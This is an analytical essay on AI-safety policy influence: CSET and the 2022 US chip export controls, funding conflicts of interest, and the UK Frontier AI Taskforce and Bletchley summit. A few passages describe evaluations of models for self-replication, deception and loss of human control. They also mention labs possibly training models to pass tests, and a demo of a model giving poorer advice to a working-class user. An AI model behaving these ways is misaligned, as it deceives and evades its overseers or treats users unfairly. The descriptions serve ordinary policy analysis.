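The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows federal agencies to borrow staff from state and local governments, universities and some nonprofits, and to lend them staff in return. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the federal Office of Personnel Management, describes the procedure. The agency and the outside institution sign a written agreement, which needs no one else's approval. The person must have worked at the institution for at least 90 days in a career position. A loan lasts up to two years, and the head of the agency can extend it for two more. The two sides negotiate how much of the salary the agency pays, from none to all of it. Federal conflict-of-interest laws bar the borrowed person from taking part in a matter where the lending institution has a financial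 interest. The loan ends if the person leaves that institution.

Agencies do not use the procedure much. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined four that seemed likely to use it often, including parts of the Defense Department. GAO reported in *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) that borrowed staff made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce at these agencies in every year from 2016 to 2020. That percentage understates their importance, because they often led complex technical projects. GAO also found that the personnel office did not know how often the government as a whole used the law, so anyone measuring one funder's reach through these loans would have no reliable total to compare it with.

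Matheny held several senior White House posts in technology and national security between March 2021 and June 2022. While there, he used the Act to bring in Buchanan, who directed CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university monthly. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) is based on records of the arrangement obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

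Taxpayers, not Moskovitz, therefore paid for Buchanan's work in the White House. The programme he had directed at CSET also had a different early backer, the Hewlett Foundation, which gave it $2 million in November 2019, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University*. Buchanan was still connected to Open Philanthropy by career and acquaintance, since he was on leave from an institution that the funder had created and largely paid for.

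Horizon's fellows are closer to that second arrangement, because Horizon pays them while they work in government offices. Politico attributes this to the same 1970 law for fellows in both Congress and agencies. But the law's definition of a federal agency, in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, covers executive departments, courts and bodies such as the Library of Congress, and doesn't list the offices of senators or representatives. Fellows in those offices come under each chamber's ethics rules, which are stricter but badly enforced.

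### What the October 2022 controls restricted

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports, published rules restricting exports to China. They covered advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers, and equipment for factories in China that could make advanced chips. Exporters needed a licence, which officials would refuse by default for most of these goods.

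For AI chips, the rule combined two measurements. The first was a computing power score, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992. Its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the department had evidently set the thresholds to just include the A100.

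Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but slower connections, at 400 gigabytes per second. The company could sell it legally for about a year. In October 2023 the department stopped using connection speed as a test and extended the controls to the A800.

The factory rules covered plants making processors of roughly the 14-nanometre generation or better, and the more advanced kinds of memory. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help such a factory, even if they shipped nothing. The controls applied to companies outside the United States too. A factory in Taiwan that used American tools or software, as practically every advanced factory does, could not make the restricted chips for a Chinese customer without an American licence.

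### The research it resembled

Two and a half years earlier, in April 2020, the Brookings Institution had published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* by Saif Khan, a CSET researcher, and Carrick Flynn. The paper was a concrete proposal, of the kind Flynn had advised the field in 2017 to hold back.

They argued that China was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories that could not make the most advanced chips without equipment from companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. If the three governments blocked sales of that equipment, China would have to keep importing its best chips, mostly from American, Taiwanese and South Korean companies. The exporting countries could then withhold chips from users and uses they considered dangerous, and sell to everyone else.

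The 2022 rules on factory equipment followed this reasoning closely. The rules on chips went further and stopped sales of the best AI chips to China as a whole. Khan and Flynn had also wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to act together, but Washington acted first and persuaded its allies later. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls in 2023.

Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, which CSET published in August 2020, divides machine learning into algorithms, data and computing power, and discusses export controls as one of the policies that affect computing power. The rule reflects this view of AI, since it targets the physical input to AI development and does not restrict algorithms.

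People moved from CSET into government along with the ideas, which is stronger evidence of influence than the resemblance alone. Khan went from CSET to the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, where he worked on technology and national security. Tarun Chhabra, who led that area for the Council, had been a senior fellow at CSET. The Washington Examiner noted that the news site Semafor had described Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of the attempt to restrict chip exports. Matheny had left in June, four months before the rules came out, so he contributed through his earlier work and the people he had hired.

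The case does not cleanly test Dafoe against Kingdon. The proposal had been in print for more than two years, as Kingdon would expect, and it was specific enough for officials to use. But somebody had to turn "deny the equipment" into legal definitions of transistor types and data rates, and at least one official had spent years learning how. It is hard to believe that the paper accounted for only a fifth of the value here, or that it would have got so far without Khan and his colleagues in government.

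### What would have happened without CSET

The United States had been tightening controls on chip exports to China for years, for reasons unrelated to CSET. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from supplying processors for Chinese supercomputers, citing work on nuclear weapons. The first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced chip-making machines, and in 2020 it stopped foreign factories that used American technology from making chips for the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. Officials used the same legal mechanism for the 2022 controls. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, also recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Matheny was one of its fifteen commissioners.

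The Commerce Department justified the controls in October 2022 by saying the chips could be used to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to aid military decision-making, and to commit human rights abuses such as surveillance. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said in September that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals in certain technologies, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". These reasons did not depend on any view about AI escaping human control.

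New chip restrictions on China were therefore likely in the early 2020s under almost any advisers. Without CSET's people, they would probably have looked more like the earlier measures, which named companies and laboratories, and they might have come later. Writing a rule that covered a whole country, with a limit based on what AI developers needed, required people who understood both AI training and chip factories. Few people in Washington did, and CSET had employed several of them.

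The public had no part in the export controls. ChatGPT did not come out until 30 November, and no accident or scandal had put AI in the news that autumn. Officials were focused on China, as they had been for years. In the terms of the preparation strategy, a window opened among specialists and their superiors, and the prepared people used it because their subject happened to overlap with a worry that both political parties shared. This is an encouraging result for placing experts in government, but less so for expecting them to choose what the government worries about.

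The 2022 chip export controls also fit poorly with the purpose of Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET. Open Philanthropy had justified the grant partly by arguing that national security officials were too concerned with technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. Three years later, the controls became the largest policy that CSET's alumni helped to make, and their declared aim was superiority. Supporters can argue that a wide lead gives the leading country time to be careful, and that control over chips would help enforce any future agreement. Critics can respond that the controls made agreement less likely and gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Brundage's 2017 warning about feeding an arms race may apply to the controls.

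### The controls from 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, when it extended them to the high-speed memory that AI chips depend on. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, it issued the much wider AI diffusion rule. The rule required licences for advanced chips in most of the world, exempted 18 close allies, and capped how much computing power most other countries could buy.

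The 2022 controls on chip exports to China are still in place. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding a different rule, the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it. The Washington Examiner reports that Anthropic, the AI company, urged the new Trump administration to keep the controls and that the administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports", which readers could misread as referring to the 2022 controls.

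The chip export controls have since become looser. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to stay below the 2023 limits. In July it reversed that decision, and later asked for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. The next month the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review. An H200 scores about 15,800 on the measure of computing power that the department introduced in 2022, more than three times the original limit.

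The licensing system was still in force in December 2026, but the results had lasted only in part. Two administrations with little else in common had kept the legal structure, the definitions and the controls on factory equipment. The limit on chips depended on what one president was willing to trade for it, and he could change it without asking anyone because Congress had never written it into law.

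### The conflict of interest

A year after the controls, Politico published the most detailed case against the advisers. It described a network of fellows, think tanks and researchers funded by Open Philanthropy, and it traced the funder's ties to the two leading AI companies. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president.

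The closest tie concerned RAND. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote about Nunn-Lugar in 2020, had investigated the CSET grant and recommended the gifts to RAND. By October 2023 he was also one of Anthropic's four directors. In September, Matheny had joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose those directors. So when Good Ventures recorded $10.5 million for RAND that October, an Anthropic director had recommended the gift and an Anthropic trustee would decide how to spend it, which looked bad even if neither man did anything improper.

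Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that it was "misguided" to think anyone involved was after profit. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat on the trust for conflicts and that its rules keep funders from influencing its findings. Matheny left the trust in December 2023, and Anthropic said he did so to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work.

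Several people in the network, among them Matheny and Jeff Alstott at RAND, wanted the government to license companies that build the most advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could afford to comply, so licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones building less dangerous systems. Both could be right, since licensing would help the leaders against a rival trying to build equally advanced models but make little difference to a start-up that only trains smaller ones.

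The theory that the advisers were working for Anthropic's benefit does not fit the companies' positions on licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". The advisers were therefore pushing a policy that one of Anthropic's founders publicly rejected. The theory does not fit the dates of the chip proposal either, since Khan and Flynn published it in 2020 and Anthropic was founded in 2021.

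Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the charge in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published that September. Cruz demanded documents on RAND's part in drafting President Biden's AI order and put Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts at $16 million, which matches two of the grant pages. But he wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies" and described Matheny as a current member of the trust, which Matheny had left nine months earlier. Most of the letter is about social media censorship, to which the funding ties have little relevance.

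In separate letters to federal agencies, Cruz argued that AI companies were using the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to shape policy from the inside. Buchanan responded in 2026, telling the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule, had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff, and had worked under a law that President Trump also used to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. This seems the most likely account of CSET, but it doesn't settle the objection, because a donor who pays a hundred people with similar views changes the mix of advice that officials hear, even if nobody gives an instruction.

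### Disclosure, and the Senate's own rule

Moskovitz's good faith does not show that the public could see what was going on. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask where the fellows came from. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon has no policy goals, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, and lets fellows and offices choose each other. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Horizon's policy is to refuse money from donors who want particular policy outcomes.

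The documents support part of this reply. The 2021 call asked for people with an interest in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology. A version from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. A programme advertised in those terms does not need to screen applicants, because they will largely select themselves. Levine also said that Open Philanthropy took no active part in choosing, training or placing the first fellows. Yet the call was written throughout in Open Philanthropy's voice and promised that "we" would introduce applicants to hiring managers. Both statements can be true, because Zwetsloot was doing the work as a consultant, but an office that received a fellow in 2022 could reasonably have thought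 it was dealing with Open Philanthropy.

Zwetsloot did not tell Politico what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, but tax filings now provide a partial answer. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which collects the filings, shows $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that, or 39%. Another $10.9 million came in 2024 through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which manage accounts for donors and do not have to name them. Horizon had found other money, as it said it would, but outsiders can't tell who gave much of it.

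The ethics rule for Senate fellows is stricter than most people in the debate assumed. A fellow funded mainly by a single company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interests, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*. The fellowship must also exist mainly to educate the fellow, and the supervising senator must publicly report who pays and how much. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that Horizon's fellows had a conflict of interest because of their funder's links to AI companies.

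Whether they broke the rule depends on what counts as an interest. If it means money, the link is indirect, running from a fellow through Horizon and Open Philanthropy to Moskovitz's shares. If it includes causes a funder cares about, a fellow paid by a foundation concerned with AI could not work on AI at all, and many long-established science fellowships would have the same problem. Congress has never enforced the rule strictly enough to settle the question. Stretton, in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, told a House committee that about 14% of 442 Senate reports filed between 2016 and 2018 omitted who was paying the fellow. The House kept no records of fellows. Stretton considered the programmes valuable, and recommended putting the forms online and giving Congress money to hire its own experts. Zwetsloot wants much the same, and has said he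 hopes fellowships like his will one day be unnecessary.

Alstott's handling of a licensing proposal in April 2023 is harder to defend. He emailed the detailed proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, the eBay founder's philanthropic group. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Hiday explained that the draft was not final. Think tank researchers do circulate drafts, and this one was marked as not being a RAND report. But Congress was hearing about a major regulatory idea from a researcher whose employer had received $5.5 million that same month from a funder with a stake in the issue, and people who disagreed had no public text to respond to.

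### Present harms and one chance at Congress

Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had a complaint that would apply even if there were nothing wrong with the funding. They feared that talk of extinction would push aside the discrimination, falsehoods and invasions of privacy that AI systems already cause. Venkatasubramanian called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He also thought Congress would give AI one burst of attention and then move on. This is close to Kingdon's view of policy windows, and it makes the choice of subject much more important.

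Hiday answered that analysts can discuss both kinds of harm at once. Levine said that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees do not share its worries about catastrophe. CSET's spokeswoman pointed to colleagues who focus on current harms, and Zwetsloot mentioned fellows who worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on distributing free COVID tests. These replies show that the network was more varied than its critics suggested. They don't fully answer the concern about limited attention, because senators may still lack time for both subjects even if analysts can discuss both.

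Venkatasubramanian had also worked in the White House, and co-wrote its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, on discrimination, privacy and automated decisions. The White House published it on 4 October 2022, three days before the chip controls. People concerned with present harms therefore had access to the same administration at the same time, but they got nonbinding principles, while the national security staff got rules backed by criminal penalties. Long-term AI risk did not push present harms aside in this case. The outcomes differed because the controls rested on an existing export law and a rivalry with China that both parties cared about, and nobody had an equivalent for biased algorithms.

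### FTX and the price in credibility

The funding could defeat the strategy's purpose if officials came to distrust anyone who had taken the money. The first threat to that trust came on 11 November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's best-known donor and was later convicted of fraud. In spring 2022, a political committee he funded had spent more than $10 million on Flynn's campaign for Congress in Oregon, and Flynn had lost the primary by a wide margin.

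There is little evidence that FTX's collapse reduced the network's access in Washington. Eleven months later, Politico introduced effective altruism as a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried", so critics could point to the connection. But the same article reported that the network's fellows were working with the three senators closest to the majority leader on AI, and it quoted Mitt Romney, a Republican, saying that testimony from Alstott and others had underscored his fear of the technology. The network's access seems to have grown in 2023. The collapse probably did more harm to the field's funding, because FTX's grant fund disappeared and left the field more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, which made the complaint about a single funder more accurate.

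The political backlash came later, mostly from the right. In September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its research chief called the movement's ideology dangerous. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, attributes the attacks mainly to the administration's opposition to AI regulation and to the movement's politics (70% of members leaned left in a 2024 survey). Forlini does not cite FTX as a cause. It is not clear that the attacks persuaded the public. In a recent poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

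Even with Republicans, the label did not disqualify everyone. Horizon's early donors included the family fund of Joe Lonsdale, a conservative technology investor, and Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists Michael Kratsios as a board member. Kratsios was chief technology officer in the first Trump administration and returned in 2025 to run the White House science office. Horizon had built ties to both parties and taken no policy positions, whereas Matheny and RAND had helped with a Democratic president's order, and they received Cruz's letter. Taking sides on a contested policy may have hurt the advisers more than the source of their money did, though the money gave their opponents something concrete to cite.

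The financial tie has meanwhile grown and changed form. According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit from them personally, but the charity can profit and spend the proceeds on AI policy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) estimates that $40 billion a year in new money could reach the field, depending on the stock-market listings of two companies.

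## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and the Bletchley summit

On 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, the British government published a white paper that proposed no AI law and no new regulator. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. Seger (2024) explains in *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* that the principles had no legal force at first, and that ministers planned to require regulators to consider them once Parliament had time to legislate. Seven months after the white paper, the government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, where the United States and China both signed a warning about catastrophic harm. British law on AI had not changed, but Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had taken up the subject himself, and a new unit inside a ministry was preparing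 to test AI models for dangers.

### From economic growth to safety

The first of that spring's public warnings came on 22 March, a week before the white paper. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk and thousands of others signed it. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, said he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

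The March letter had no visible effect on British policy. On 24 April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are general-purpose systems that developers train on huge amounts of data and then adapt to many uses. The taskforce's job was to accelerate British capability in these systems, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) described the purpose as sovereignty and competitiveness. In an Effective Altruism Forum post, *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, Pieters (2023) also thought the main motive was economic growth. The announcement did mention safety, as Business Connect Magazine reported, but mostly because people and businesses would not adopt systems they did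 not trust.

A month later, on 24 May, Sunak received Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the fullest account of the meeting, they politely discussed economic opportunities before Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, invited them to a summit, and got each of them to promise his government access to new models before release.

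One detail in TIME's account doesn't fit the timeline, because the Center for AI Safety published that declaration six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, or TIME's two sources may have combined separate conversations. Sunak and the executives did address the subject that day, in a joint statement that mentioned existential threats alongside disinformation and national security, according to a Reuters report carried by Rappler. Hassabis also briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, the New Statesman (2026) reported.

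Sunak announced the summit in early June. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at that point as "in a state of panic" about the extinction statement. On 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) told technology companies that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of extreme risks. He announced that the three laboratories would give "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. He also said that the £100 million, which his ministers had presented in April as an investment in capability, meant Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other government.

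Judging by the dates, the warnings seem to have influenced Sunak more than ChatGPT did. ChatGPT had been out for five months when the government set up a taskforce for growth and then changed its approach over the next seven weeks. It probably also mattered that Sunak heard about the danger from the people building the technology, whom he quoted when he explained himself.

Sunak's ambitions for Britain made him receptive. He told the same audience that he wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and the government's 2017 industrial strategy had already aimed for international leadership in safe and ethical AI. Safety was one of the few parts of the field Britain could hope to lead, because Google owned DeepMind and Britain had no independent company on OpenAI's scale. The government changed its spending and diplomacy but kept the white paper's approach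 to regulation, although Stephenson Harwood's *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023) interpreted the speech as a move towards more regulation.

### A start-up inside a ministry

The government named Ian Hogarth as chair of the taskforce on 18 June. Hogarth had founded the concert listings company Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural. He had also co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In April he had argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race towards what he called "God-like AI". He took the job unpaid while continuing to work as an investor, and reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary.

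The government modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist like Hogarth, had led the buying of COVID vaccines with a direct line to the prime minister. Ministers promised Hogarth the same agility and delegated authority in the UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Legally, though, the taskforce was an ordinary part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's top official answered for the taskforce's spending, and the usual Treasury controls applied. It could move fast mainly because everyone in Whitehall knew the prime minister wanted it to.

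On 7 September the unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce and published its first progress report. Hogarth announced an advisory board of seven. The AI researchers were Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award, and Paul Christiano, who had led language model alignment work at OpenAI. The members from national security were Anne Keast-Butler, head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, an investor who was helping to organise the summit.

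Five days later, Hogarth explained the mixture to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). A model that writes software well can help with cyberattacks, and one that is good at biology can help someone plan a biological attack. AI companies had been trying to work out the security implications alone, while the officials who knew about such attacks had little contact with the people building the models.

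Recruiting was hard. Hogarth said companies were offering researchers ten times what government could pay. He tracked progress by adding up the years of frontier AI experience on his research team. When he arrived, a department of about 1,500 civil servants had only one researcher with such experience, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years. After 11 weeks, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the total at over 50 years, and its second report, on 30 October, put it at 150.

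These numbers show that Hogarth could recruit, which many people had doubted a government could do, but they are a poor measure of what he called state capacity. A professor with 20 years of experience would add nearly seven times as much to the total as Rajkumar did, yet Hogarth credited Rajkumar with shaping many of the department's efforts on AI safety. On 12 September the team had ten people with frontier expertise, who averaged about five years of experience each. Not all of them were full time. Yarin Gal, the research director, kept his post at Oxford. The total leaves out the security specialists, whom Hogarth considered essential. It also doesn't measure how long people would stay, how good their tests were, or whether a company would change a model because of what they found.

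The taskforce borrowed much of its expertise. By the end of October it had 11 partner organisations, including these:

| Partner | What it brought |
|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Tests of whether a model could copy itself and adapt without human help, already tried on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models |
| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity |
| Apollo Research | Tests for deceptive behaviour and loss of human control |
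| Collective Intelligence Project | Two staff on loan, to develop tests for social effects |
| RAND, Redwood Research, Center for AI Safety | Further research on severe risks, and links to other scientists |

Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, later told MPs that some of these organisations were "quite small". The team had barely existed in June, and it could hardly have had tests to show in November without them.

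Access to the models was the weakest part of the arrangement. Sunak had announced it before anyone had agreed what it would involve. According to TIME, the government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network and a company's most valuable secret. The laboratories refused, partly because other governments would then ask for the same. Officials found they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted that asking for the weights had been a mistake.

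The testers still worried that companies might watch the tests and train their models to pass. As a compromise, the laboratories agreed to keep no logs and not to require testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed to keep classified information out of the models. They could ask about a harmless virus, for example, and infer how well the model would help with a dangerous one.

Clifford gave MPs a slightly different version on 8 November, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said the government had "not asked at this stage" for full weights because it did not need them. That was accurate for November but, if TIME is right, left out the refusal that summer. Clifford also said the formal access agreements with the three laboratories were still under negotiation, five months after Sunak announced the deal.

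### Who let the researchers in

According to the preparation strategy, when a chance to change policy arises, officials will turn to experts who have spent years preparing. In Britain such experts did enter government, but not in the order the planners had in mind.

| Background | Main people | When they became involved |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and governance research | Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Jade Leung, staff of the partner organisations | Mostly September and October |
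| University machine learning | Nitarshan Rajkumar, Yoshua Bengio, Yarin Gal | Rajkumar in April, the others by September |
| Technology investment and start-ups | Matt Clifford, Ian Hogarth, Henry de Zoete | Clifford in spring, Hogarth in June, de Zoete during 2023 |
| Career government service | Ollie Ilott, Emran Mian, Anne Keast-Butler, Matt Collins | Already in government |

Clifford helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023 and was useful because he was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, according to TIME's profile of him. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who want to start technology companies, and chaired the government's research agency ARIA. De Zoete was Sunak's adviser on AI. He also worked in the education ministry, as digital director of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union, and in technology start-ups (Trendall,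 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). The taskforce's director, Ilott, had run the prime minister's domestic private office and worked on COVID strategy. Hogarth thanked him for his "General Groves" energy, a reference to the head of the wartime atomic bomb project.

None of these men had followed the careers that 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy promoted. They had the prime minister's trust, and once they won a budget and a mandate, they looked for people who knew how to test a frontier model. Leung is the clearest example of someone the strategy had prepared. She co-founded GovAI, wrote her 2019 Oxford doctorate on governing AI, and held governance roles at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. She joined the taskforce in October, four months after Sunak announced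 the summit.

Rajkumar comes closest to an exception. He paused his doctorate to join the department in April, the month the government announced the taskforce, and arrived before Hogarth. But Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, recruited him, and he had only three years of experience. His case is therefore better evidence for being willing to move at short notice, which Flynn had recommended in 2017, than for spending a decade building seniority.

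The safety researchers have a better claim to have drawn the government's attention from outside. The Center for AI Safety wrote the extinction statement and collected the signatures, and the idea that advanced AI might escape human control had circulated among these researchers for years before company heads repeated it to Sunak. The statement was public persuasion, which the early plans had valued much less than quiet advice. Muehlhauser had favoured research and training over campaigns when deciding what to fund. But two open letters that spring did more to get Sunak's attention than any adviser inside the British government is known to have done.

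The AI Council, a committee of independent experts, had advised ministers since 2019, but its credibility and access to officials did not secure it a place when the prime minister took over the subject. It had made 16 recommendations in 2021 and helped to shape that year's national strategy. Seger dates its last meeting to 21 June 2023, three days after Hogarth's appointment. One former member, the Cambridge machine learning professor Neil Lawrence, supported the taskforce in general but asked the Lords committee why work on security was not in the Ministry of Defence. He also warned that a separate central group can bring in technical knowledge quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of an organisation.

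The government would still have had a £100 million taskforce without the safety researchers, because ministers had announced it to promote economic growth. The taskforce would probably have spent more of the money on AI for public services, which was still formally part of its remit in September. Open Philanthropy had funded several of the taskforce's partners, including Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and RAND, and it is hard to see who else would have had tests for loss of control ready in 2023. This evidence suggests that field building supplied the staff and methods, and that investors with political connections decided when to use them.

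### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Clifford told MPs it was held so quickly because he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished in the summer of 2022 at a rumoured cost of $60 million. Nobody could predict what the new models would be able to do.

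On the first day of the summit, taskforce researchers opened the roundtables with ten-minute demonstrations of misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. In one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice to a user who seemed to be working class. Mian acknowledged that much of the work behind the demonstrations had not yet been peer reviewed.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that the most capable models could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm. Two weeks earlier, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak was pushing other governments to accept this description. The signatories pledged to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies suited to their own circumstances, and meet again. None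 of this was binding, and Clifford called the declaration a communiqué that created no formal obligations.

Two follow-up commitments were more concrete. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits, and the governments commissioned a "State of the Science" report from Bengio and experts nominated by each country. The report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments without telling them what to do.

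The agreement on testing came from a smaller meeting on the second day. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to work with the governments of the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea to test their next models for serious risks before releasing them. China did not take part. Clifford denied that there had been a disagreement. He said that Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets and that the countries had no history of cooperating on security.

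He gave MPs two reasons why companies' own tests were not enough. The companies did not know what the intelligence services knew about biological and cyber threats, and they would also be under more pressure to hurry. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor, and it would find that much harder next time. The agreement did not remove this pressure, because it gave governments no power to delay a release. Clifford said a company could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

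Sunak said that the agreements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity", as Kinnard (2023) reported for the Associated Press. Outside commentators judged the summit more favorably than many people had expected. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, called the result a major diplomatic breakthrough. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* placed it at the upper end of what had seemed plausible, though it suggested that British influence might already have peaked. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found the progress "limited, but meaningful" and noted that there were few details about access.

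A comparison with 1946 supports the more cautious verdicts. The United Nations vote for the American atomic plan also looked historic, but the plan soon failed because it required the Soviet Union to give up something it wanted. A rival power signed the Bletchley Declaration, but did not have to give up anything to do so. The declaration was worth having as a way to keep officials talking until they knew more, but it did not test whether anyone would accept a limit.

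### Distant risks and company voices

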